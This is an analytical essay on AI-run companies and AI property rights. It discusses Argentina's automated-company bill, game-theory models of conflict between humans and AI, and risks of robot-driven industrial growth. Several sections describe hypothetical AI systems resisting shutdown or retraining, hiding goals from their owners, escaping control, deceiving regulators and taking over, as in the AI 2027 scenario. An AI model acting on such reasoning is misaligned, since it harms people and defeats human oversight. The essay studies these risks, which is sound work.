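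The Argentine lawyer Jorge Grispo writes in iProfesional's *¿Quién responde si una empresa manejada por IA causa un daño?* that an injured person needs somebody responsible, assets that a court can seize, and at least a minimal explanation of what happened. A factory can provide the assets, unless a lender has first claim on them, but it can't provide the responsible person or the explanation. An ownerless automated company might have no human who chose the robot's settings or could explain them.

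Ana's agent already has the key Harari describes, through her LLC, but Ana can take it back without giving a reason. If the agent started buying equipment she did not understand, she could shut down the shop because she was uneasy, even if it was lawful and profitable. A government that respects the rule of law normally cannot do that. It would need evidence of a violation, and the agent could use the company's money to contest the case.

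An ownerless company would also keep its profits. Suppose the shop is worth $1 million and earns 20% a year. If Ana takes out half the profit and the agent reinvests the rest, the shop is worth about $2.6 million after ten years. If nobody takes anything out, it is worth about $6.2 million. Few businesses can earn 20% for a decade, but the gap would appear at any positive return. When such a company closed, the law would have to decide who received the money left after creditors were paid, since that money normally goes to the owners.

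The bill dissolves a DAO whose main protocol can never run again, and the human administrators would be particularly valuable at that point if the DAO owned a factory. A DAO that held only tokens might leave little to manage, but one with a foundry could leave a hot furnace, a yard full of metal and suppliers at the gate for somebody to deal with.

### The safeguards that the bill left out

Emiliano Kargieman, a technology entrepreneur who supports autonomous companies, originally proposed that each one be overseen by supervisory bodies, carry insurance and have an off switch. A committee of humans would be jointly liable for the company's actions, so an injured person could sue the committee's members as well as the company. The government's bill took up the idea of autonomous companies without this set of conditions. Kargieman later told the Senate committee that such companies need more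 regulation than traditional ones, according to Infobae.

Some of these conditions would matter more than others in a factory. Insurance would help an injured passer-by even if all the company's machines were pledged to a bank. An off switch is simple for a robot arm, but a furnace or a chemical reactor has to shut down in the right order, so its switch would have to start a safe shutdown procedure that the agent could not block. The liable committee would change the proposal most, because people who could lose their savings would want a fee for the risk and the authority to stop the machines. They would end up with much of an owner's control and most of an owner's losses, which would give them a strong reason to watch Kargieman's company even if it had no shareholders.

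A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies with limited liability, but each would need a human living in Argentina who answers for the lawful operation of its AI system. Companies above a certain size or level of risk would have to insure against harm to others. Every automated company would have to keep records from which an authority or court could reconstruct important automated decisions.

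That bill also penalizes leaving the human's post empty. After 30 days, the administrators and members who tolerated the vacancy must personally pay any obligations that arose during it. This gives owners a good reason to find a replacement. The penalty could not work on a company that had no members and only AI agents as administrators, but the bill also requires companies to identify the human who ultimately controls or benefits from them.

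### The bill in the Senate

The Senate's General Legislation Committee began its hearings on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the minister, Sturzenegger, said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. He also called the plan an "experiment" and acknowledged that Argentine company law had no comparable precedent. The lack of precedent weakens his safety claim, because it also leaves little reason to think the companies would be as safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists objections concerning liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

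The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado*. Many of the experts who testified that month were more interested in the rest of the reform. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* describes two law specialists who praised the reform's tools for resolving shareholder disputes. Officials from La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the reform would intrude on the provinces' power over company registers. This complaint also matters for AI-run companies, because Milei's argument relies on registers that can keep track of them.

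On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, so that responsibility would not disappear if there was "a disaster" behind one of them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the original plan. Although Bullrich spoke of human control, she also said that the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, which could be another company. Unless the final wording requires a human at the end of the chain, one AI-run company could take responsibility for another.

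Article 14's definition could create a second gap. If the new duty applied only to automated companies, a factory that needed a single employee might avoid it while an AI agent made all the management decisions under article 102. In a September letter to Bullrich, more than thirty civil society groups proposed a rule that would close this gap. They asked senators to delete article 14 and the articles on DAOs, and to rewrite article 102 so that a human must authorise and document every significant act that a company takes through AI. For a machine shop, that would presumably cover buying a second site but not choosing which part to cut next.

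The letter also says that critics proposed seventeen minimum conditions for automated companies at the June hearing and that the government rejected them all. Opposition came from industry as well as campaigners. The Argentine Industrial Union, whose members include many of the country's manufacturers, asked the Senate to remove both the automated company and the DAO. The groups did not rule out AI-run companies permanently, but they wanted a separate law with compulsory audits and insurance.

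By late September the bill was on hold, but the companies inspectorate had put some of the less controversial changes into effect by resolution. Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026) reports that a company could now combine unrelated activities, use an electronic address as its registered office and accept cryptocurrency as capital. These changes make it easier for an AI agent to handle a company's paperwork, but none removes the need for people behind the company.

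The ordinary session of Congress ended on 30 November without a Senate vote on the companies bill. Infobae's *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II, el Senado aprobó* (2026) describes the measures the Senate approved in its late-November sitting, which included harsher penalties for destroying farm machinery but nothing on AI-run companies. Milei then called an extraordinary session for December, but the bill is not among the eleven subjects on the agenda, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno confirmó el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026) and La Nación's *El Gobierno confirmó el temario de sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress may take up only the listed subjects, so the bill cannot move again before 2027 unless the government adds it.

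## The case for giving AI systems property rights of their own

The Argentine and Delaware proposals both leave title with a company. Some scholars would grant the broadest permission and let certain AI systems own property in their own names. Their main reason is safety. They think an AI system that can legally earn and keep property has less reason to fight people than one whose owner may delete it at any time.

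The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most developed case for AI property rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They would give capable AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to hold property, and to sue people who wrongfully harm them or their belongings (tort claims).

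### Why they expect a fight

The argument concerns future AI systems whose goals only partly match people's and which can take others' likely actions into account when planning. They must also be powerful enough that either side could win a conflict between them and humanity. People could switch off a much weaker system, and would pose little threat to a much stronger one. The argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

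Under current law, an AI system would belong to its developer. If the AI shared 40% of the developer's goals, the developer would prefer one that shared 80%, and so would have a reason to shut down or retrain the AI. Either step would stop the AI from pursuing its current goals, so it would have a reason to resist. If it did, the police and eventually the army would side with the developer.

In Salib and Goldstein's simplified model, humans and AI systems each choose either to attack the other side or to leave it alone. A human attack includes shutdown, retraining and total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

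| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 3,000 by leaving humans alone too and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by holding back and 1,000 by attacking. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

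The numbers are only illustrative, but their order matters. It reflects the assumptions that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that attacking is better than being caught defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely applicable and the hardest case to solve. That choice also makes conflict almost certain before any rights are granted, which affects how good the rights look by comparison.

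### Why a promise is not enough

The two sides could sign a peace treaty, but no court could enforce it. If one side broke it by destroying the other, there might be nobody left to bring the case or judge it. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help either, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

Salib and Goldstein also test a guarantee against deletion that still lets the owner make the AI work as hard as the owner likes. In their example, the guarantee gives an AI that obeys 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so the peace holds.

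This result is fragile, because no guarantee works if a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, and then the AI would do better to attack. The guarantee is also hard to believe, since humans would fund everything it gives the AI and would be tempted to withdraw it later.

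### How trade changes the choice

Ordinary sales can be prisoner's dilemmas too. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their word and 1 each if neither does. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. With an enforceable contract, the victim can sue, and the cheat is left with 2 after paying damages and legal costs, which is less than the 3 from an honest deal.

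Suppose Ana promises her agent 5% of the machine shop's profits, to spend on computing time for a project of its own. Today she could break the promise or empty the account, and the agent would have no claim against her. A right to contract would let it sue for its share, and a right to property would let it keep the money. A right to bring tort claims would let it sue anyone who deliberately wrecked what it bought.

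In the podcast episode *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), host Daniel Filan asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose without any change in the law. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Large transactions between strangers need courts, and at present the law would treat money in an AI system's digital wallet as the developer's property.

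Salib and Goldstein propose replacing one huge agreement that nobody can enforce with many small ones that courts can enforce. For example, people might sell an AI some computing power in return for a vaccine. If either side broke that deal, the courts would still be there to hear the case. Each exchange has a payoff of 3 for each side, while an attack has a payoff of 5,000 but can happen only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking.

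### What happens when the future counts for less

That sum gives a gain in ten years the same weight as a gain today. Game theorists usually include a discount factor, written δ, which is the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. If δ is 0.9, 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. The factor can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, T is the payoff for cheating someone who cooperates, R is the payoff when both cooperate, and P is the payoff when both cheat. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Cooperating forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds if

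R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the sale without a contract, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so cooperation requires a δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. This means traders can cooperate without a court if they care at least half as much about the next deal as about this one. At a δ of 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating 9, but at 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

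The calculation works because the victim of a cheat can retaliate later. If one side can disempower the other for good, nobody is left to retaliate, and the attacker collects the whole prize at once. Peace then holds only if the value of continued trade exceeds the expected value of an attack:

r/(1 − δ) > A.

Here r is the gain from each round of trade, and A is the average gain from an attack, allowing for its costs and the chance that it fails. With Salib and Goldstein's figures, r is 3 and A is 5,000, so δ must be above 0.9994 instead of 0.5.

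How much patience peace requires depends on how often the two sides trade. Salib describes a choice they face every day. If they trade daily, peace would survive even if gains lost up to about 20% of their value for each year of delay, but if they made only one deal a month, it would fail even if gains lost just 1% a year.

Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but this is true only when the discount factor, δ, is above the threshold. At a δ of 0.999, trade that continued forever would be worth 3,000 today, so no number of rounds could match an attack worth 5,000.

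Salib and Goldstein's model also gives an attacker a total payoff of 5,000, no matter how much trade came before. In reality, an AI that had earned money would probably keep it if it won a war. Past trade would not make an attack less attractive, so the 1,667 exchanges must all be in the future to deter one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation needs a game with no fixed last round. An AI that expected people to have nothing left to sell after a certain year would have a reason to attack before then.

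Even when trade is worth more than an attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking as well, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If long-run trade is worth 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will choose trade. If it is worth 10,000, each side needs to be only about 17% sure. Peace would therefore be fragile if trade had only a small advantage. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would itself help, because it would show AI systems that people intend to trade.

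### Owners who fear a precedent

The trading argument works only while people have something to sell. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property rights could protect people even after their labour became worthless. If a group of AI systems seized everything humans own, each system would have to consider that its own property might be seized next. Owners would stop investing, and there would be less for anyone to buy.

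Assadi gives the example of Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution, take all of it and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. A similar fear might restrain an AI that wanted only to own as many paper clips as possible. As long as it could not win alone, it might get more of them by working, investing and buying.

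Assadi acknowledges limits to the argument. A single AI that overtook all of civilisation would have no other owners to alarm. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI capability driven by software alone at 5–10%, but that estimate predates most of the progress made in 2026. AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly would not need property law to keep peace among themselves. They might also agree that only AI systems could own things, giving each of them a clear reason to feel safe.

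Assadi replies that denying rights to AI systems is what would make them see humans and AIs as opposing camps. But a clear boundary between groups can limit the fear of a precedent. In the nineteenth century, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokee and took their land. Assadi points out that this made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened later wars. Yet settlers kept buying and selling land without fearing that theirs would be taken too.

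Assadi also expects a benefit that Salib and Goldstein leave out. If AI systems could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building systems that wanted to pay it back. That would give companies a commercial reason to work out how to align AI with human goals. It might also lead them to build systems that were loyal only to the company.

Matthew Barnett argues for granting AI agents legal freedoms, including the right to own their labour. An agent that its owner fully controls has a reason to hide any goal the owner might remove. If it had a lawful way to pursue that goal, it could bargain openly. Barnett expects such agents to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over, so they would probably seek freedom by escaping or asking for it. If they turned out to share human goals, people would lose little by granting the freedoms, since the agents could give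 their income away.

Critics answer that an agent will have a reason to deceive whatever limits the law sets. An AI that wants paper clips would get more of them if it could own property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly started a pandemic that helped its business. Most people would never consider that, partly because they want others to approve of them, and an AI might not want approval. Barnett responds that good institutions can make cooperation worthwhile for agents with very different goals. That may be true of most agents most of the time, but property rights remove only an AI's need to hide that it wants property. Barnett does not propose giving up other controls.

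### If the AI is much stronger

Salib and Goldstein argue that even a far more capable AI could have reason to trade with people, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billings, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because steering robots to do it would take chips away from its other work.

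The case for AI property rights depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Robots could also weaken the case, because an AI that owned machines able to maintain its servers with very little computing power would not need to hire anybody.

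Even if peace lasts, its terms may be poor for humans. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40%. Both would prefer a deal that gave them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war and humans 8%. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it might leave humans with little more than 8%.

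### If the rights pay for the attack

An AI with property could spend it on preparing for war. Salib and Goldstein say this would make matters worse only if the AI started out moderately powerful and its new resources made it so strong that it no longer feared a war or gained from trade. Their model predicts a conflict even if AIs have no rights, so in the worst case rights would delay it, though people could have no hope of winning the later war.

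Some proponents would attach duties to these rights to keep AI systems from escaping human control. An AI could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Such penalties would matter only to an AI that had something to lose, such as property.

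Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to self-improvement, reproduction and broad privacy, because each could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. They also suggest that people should invest in defences, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

AI systems could have the right to sue and still be subject to an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AI systems had rights as if they had none. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that, unlike a human, an AI can go offline for a time without permanent harm. A law could therefore let officials stop a dangerous system at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

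The weakest part of the reply is the claim that rights could at worst delay a war, because it follows from the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose. If people could control such a system by monitoring it, or if both sides already preferred peace, there might be no war to delay, and the AI's new wealth would be an added danger. Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant rights too early than too late, perhaps as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them. They argue that systems at that stage would be weak enough for people to control.

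### Who the owner would be

If Ana's agent owned one of the mills and somebody made a thousand copies of the agent, it would be unclear whether the mill had one owner or a thousand. The copies might start with the same goal and later receive different instructions or training. If one copy broke the law, taking the mill from another would not punish the one responsible, and it might not deter either of them.

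Salib and Goldstein avoid the problem by treating all AI systems as one player in their model. They think this could be realistic at first, because copies with identical goals that can coordinate would act like a single decision-maker. It would become less realistic as different developers' systems began to compete. They oppose a right to reproduce partly in response to this, since an AI could otherwise copy itself until it outnumbered humanity.

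*How to Count AIs*, which the same two authors wrote with the law professor Yonathan Arbel, gives a more detailed answer. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The company would have a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The AI manager could give other AI systems limited permission to use the certificate.

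The certificate connects each action to a human owner but does not show which AI systems share a goal. According to the article, competition should solve this problem. An AI manager that gave the certificate to a copy with different goals could lose the company's money and computing power, so it would have a reason to choose and check its subordinates carefully. Companies whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of resources. Those that survived would behave more like single agents with stable goals, so fines could deter them.

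This solution gives up part of the original proposal because an A-corp has human owners, which puts it on the fifth rung of the ladder with Delaware's AIC. If the owners can withdraw the profits or replace the AI as manager at will, the AI has less of its own to lose. It might still value the resources it manages, but its position would depend on the owners' goodwill unless the law or a contract limited their powers.

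### Whether AI systems would believe it

A government that grants AI systems property rights can also repeal them, but Salib and Goldstein argue that people would want to honor those rights because trade with AI systems would make people richer too. They point out that foreign companies cannot vote but rarely face taxes high enough to make their property worthless, since such taxes would drive away valuable business. As a warning, they cite Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of Jewish merchants and frightened off foreign traders, who could not recover their loans once a debtor was in prison.

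Granting AI systems rights early might be more convincing than granting them late. People could exploit a weak AI without paying it, so choosing to pay would show that they were serious. Salib and Goldstein also argue that an early grant could be reversed. If some AI systems attempted a takeover, people would probably unite against sharing the world with AIs, and the rights would not stop them.

These two arguments conflict. An AI that had obeyed every law could lose its property because of what another AI had done, and it would know this in advance. The promise would be easier to believe if only systems that had broken the law could lose their property, but this requires a reliable way to identify them.

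People may also be tempted to break the promise. If they expected AI systems to overtake them, they might prefer to attack while they could still win. Trade reduces this temptation, but people, like the AI systems, would keep the peace only if they valued their share of future trade more than an attack. That share might shrink as the AI systems grew stronger.

### Would money do instead of factories?

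None of these arguments clearly requires an AI to own a factory. In Salib and Goldstein's main example, the AI sells a service and buys computing time. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The participants did not need to run a factory to have a stake in peace, but they were human, so the trial is weak evidence of how an AI would behave.

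The kind of property matters because an asset can deter an attack and also make one easier. Let H be the value of what an AI owns, V the value of its future trade, W what it would gain by winning a war, and p its chance of winning. Suppose it keeps its property if it wins and loses everything if it fails. Peace is then worth H + V and an attack is worth p(H + W), so the AI prefers peace if

(1 − p)H + V > pW.

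Take a W of 5,000 and a V of 1,000.

| What the AI owns | Chance of winning | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1,000 | 2,500 | Attack |
| Money worth 4,000 | 50% | 3,000 | 2,500 | Peace |
| Factories worth 4,000 that help it fight | 80% | 1,800 | 4,000 | Attack |

The money gives the AI a reason to keep the peace, because it could lose the money in a war. The factories are worth just as much, but they also make the AI more likely to win, so it risks less and can expect to gain more by fighting. An AI with the factories would be better off keeping the peace only if future trade were worth more than 3,200. The figures are invented, and many factories would not help anyone to fight, but the example shows that giving an AI property it could lose is not enough to keep the peace if that property also makes it likely to win a war.

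Money has a drawback too, because it is harder to seize than a factory. The safest asset for this purpose might be a balance at a bank that obeys court orders, or a right to a share of a company's profits with no say in how the company runs its machines. The law would also have to stop the AI from using the money to control a factory through someone else.

Some AI systems might have goals that need machinery, and money would give them little reason to keep the peace if it could not buy what they wanted. An AI that wants paper clips could still order them from a factory that people own. An AI with more unusual needs could rent machine time by the hour, and the owner could still end the arrangement.

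Proposals differ on how much an AI should be able to own. Salib and Goldstein would forbid weapons and spending on political influence, but they do not exclude factories or robots, and they propose no cap on wealth. Assadi expects AI systems to invest like other owners. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, would limit an AI's property to its own weights and the computing power it needs, which would rule out most physical capital, though possibly not data centres. But Sekatskaya would also protect AI systems from any interference without their consent, including retraining, which goes much further than Salib and Goldstein's three rights.

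A cap on wealth would be hard to apply. If each AI could hold $1 million, a thousand copies could hold $1 billion between them, so the cap would need to count copies with shared goals as one owner. The cap would also have to leave the AI free to spend. If an AI had reached its limit and could not use further earnings, future trade would be worth nothing to it, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the value of that trade.

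## Would owning factories and robots give AI systems dangerous power?

A cap on what an AI system may own makes sense only if owning a lot of machinery would be dangerous. Supporters of exclusion laws can argue that a few factories might grow into an industry that nobody could stop. Supporters of AI-run companies can reply that a court officer can reach a factory more easily than almost anything else that software might control. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes AI systems gaining power from people losing it, and asks what would have to be true for one to lead to the other. With physical capital, the worry is that machines earn income that buys more machines, and robots take over building and repairing robots, until the system no longer needs people and they cannot switch it off without great loss.

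### From income to more machines

The start of the chain needs no new technology, since Ana's shop can already spend its profits on another mill. Robots that could replace workers would make reinvestment far more attractive. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

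That sum assumes a cheap robot that works as well as a person. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the current cost of a humanoid in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the robot would take about nine months to pay for itself, or eighteen if it worked at half a person's speed. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt whether humanoids will bring car makers the efficiency that promoters claim.

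The $30 wage would not last either. A hundred million such robots working around the clock would supply as many hours as about 440 million full-time workers, and the price of their work would fall long before there were that many robots. An early owner could still make a fortune, but later robots would take longer to pay for themselves.

An owner like Ana can stop the process at this step by withdrawing the profits, but nobody could withdraw them from an ownerless company or from an AI system that held legal title itself.

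### Robots that build robots

A business that earns 20% a year and reinvests all of it doubles in just under four years. Robots that could make everything they needed, including more robots, might multiply much faster, because the only limit on their growth would be how quickly machinery could copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research group Forethought, expect AI to accelerate industrial growth in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology produces microscopic machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. The estimate for nanotechnology relies partly on comparisons with living things and is much more speculative than the one for robot factories.

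A fleet of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would grow to 3.2 million after five years and about 102 million after ten, with half of the final fleet built in the tenth year. It would pass today's total of 5 million industrial robots during the sixth year. A government that waited until then to act would have a little over four years before the fleet reached 102 million.

Binder tests the yearly doubling with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Suppose machines are the only product, and $1 million worth of them makes $0.9 million worth of new machines a year while $0.1 million worth wear out. The stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, so it doubles in about ten months (0.693 / 0.8 ≈ 0.87 years). Binder does the same calculation for about 400 American industries at once, using production methods from 2017 and assuming that machines do all the work.

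The table gives Binder's results for factories that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds a cost or delay to the row above it. The last column applies each rate to 100,000 robots, assuming everything the robots need grows at the same rate.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 491 million |
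| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 270 million |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 110 million |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 37 million |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 2.5 million |

Every row shows fast growth by historical standards, since the world economy now takes about twenty years to double. But the result after ten years varies by a factor of 200, so 102 million is an illustration, not a forecast. The rates also apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. If growth starts from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, although robot output could reach tens of millions within a few years.

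Most economists expect much less. In a widely cited estimate, Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would add about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, which it has since far surpassed. Binder thinks a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. Such a forecast may still prove right for physical work. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

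### What could slow the robots down

Metals are a fairly small obstacle to growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder finds that a realistic rise in the cost of ores would reduce the growth rate by about 0.02. Oil matters more, because building up four times today's capital stock would use most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran entirely on solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 a year, and one that ran on nuclear power at 0.50, so either would double in about a year and a half. Binder expects electricity generation to grow slowly at first, taking about four years to double the first time.

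An AI system that owned many robot factories could still be unable to buy the chips to run its robots. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and a few firms use them. Binder's model leaves out this limit because it assumes that more spending can always buy more chips. Chips barely slow growth in the model, where even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time only from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

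Skilled repair might resist automation for longer than assembly. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is a good answer about growth, but the machines would still stop if those workers refused to come in. The last few tasks that only people can do may therefore matter more for safety than their share of the work suggests.

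The biggest obstacle for any one AI system is that Binder's figures describe a whole economy, and a humanoid factory is a small part of one industry. To reproduce the factory without outsiders, its owner would also need mines, smelters, power stations and chip plants. Otherwise it would depend on suppliers, any of which could interrupt production by refusing to sell.

Today's robot factories are far from self-sufficient. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 where robots help to make other robots. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory that can build an android* gives the plant's planned output as 10,000 humanoids a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. Mixnews's *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that people still work there and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work the robots do on their own. One UBTECH model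 can change its own battery in about three minutes, but people still have to service and repair it.

Assembly, at least, can expand very quickly. Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) reports that another company, PrimeBOT, raised its daily capacity from 10 humanoids to 240 in 37 days, doubling about every eight days. PrimeBOT could presumably do this because other firms already made the motors, batteries and chips, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast robots could multiply without those suppliers.

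### When switching it off becomes expensive

Suppose AI-run factories made most of a country's medicines and spare parts. Shutting them down would harm the country's citizens, so the government might tolerate a good deal of misconduct before doing so. Governments faced a similar problem in 2008, when they rescued banks whose collapse would have hurt the rest of the economy.

How much Ana would lose by dismissing her AI agent depends on whether her mills can run without it. If another program can run them, she loses perhaps a day's production. If the agent has redesigned the mills so that nothing else can operate them, she may have to scrap them. A rule that every large factory must be able to run under different software, or shut down safely, would therefore address this dependence more directly than a rule about who owns it.

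### Special zones for robots

Permits are the bottleneck that governments can remove themselves. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how competition might push them to do it. In the version where the arms race continues, American and Chinese AI systems each persuade their own military in 2028 that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments then create special economic zones where new factories and laboratories can be built without the usual red tape and AI acts as central planner.

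Investors put in trillions of dollars, and the American system directs human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy speeds this up. More zones follow around the world in 2029, partly because early investors have become trillionaires. In 2030, the AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and then kills almost everyone.

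People could hold title to the factories through nearly all of this scenario. Human investors supply the money, and in 2028 the AI still needs permission for major decisions, although officials almost always accept its advice. The AI gains the power to manage factories and an exemption from the rules that would have slowed it down. An exclusion law such as Utah's would not forbid either.

Several real proposals include the regulatory exemption but not the AI planner. Asia Business Daily's *'Special Act on Physical AI' Proposed Ahead of Jensen Huang's Visit* describes a South Korean bill from June 2026 that would set up pilot areas with regulatory exemptions, speed up approvals and create a committee under the prime minister. South Korea already has regulatory free zones that cover AI robots. It has also opened a base in Boston to demonstrate them, according to Asia Business Daily's *KOSME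 Establishes U.S. Demonstration Hub for Global Innovation Regulatory Free Zone*.

In the United Arab Emirates, the blockchain company peaq promotes a "Machine Economy Free Zone". peaq (2025) announced that Dubai's virtual assets regulator had acknowledged the zone and would support it case by case, which is much less than a general waiver. In the United States, AI companies and some states want zones that would speed up data centre construction. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* objects that such zones lack ways to hold companies accountable to the community, and that residents rarely see the benefits.

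Governments also face competitive pressure to allow the robots. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, which warns that America could lose the robotics race, describes a Chinese campaign to be able to deploy tens of thousands of humanoids by the end of 2026. Binder argues that if one US state kept the robots out, the factories would go to a neighboring state, and that a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. A government that waived its rules to win such a race would find it hard to restore them before the race ended.

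### The slower route

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without an arms race or a hostile AI. Today's economy serves people fairly well partly because it depends on their work and spending. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not.

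Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Factories and data centres make absolute disempowerment easier to imagine than software alone would, because they compete with households for electricity.

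Companies run by AI might also come to prefer dealing with each other, because they could close deals faster. Kulveit and colleagues take this idea from Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who call the result a "production web". A production web would weaken the argument that any single AI owner depends on outside suppliers. A mine, a smelter and a robot factory, for example, might depend on each other but not on people.

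Voters could in principle stop this by taxing or regulating the companies. But a government that relied on taxes from AI-run businesses would depend less on its citizens. Binder compares it to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore their people because oil revenue funds the government.

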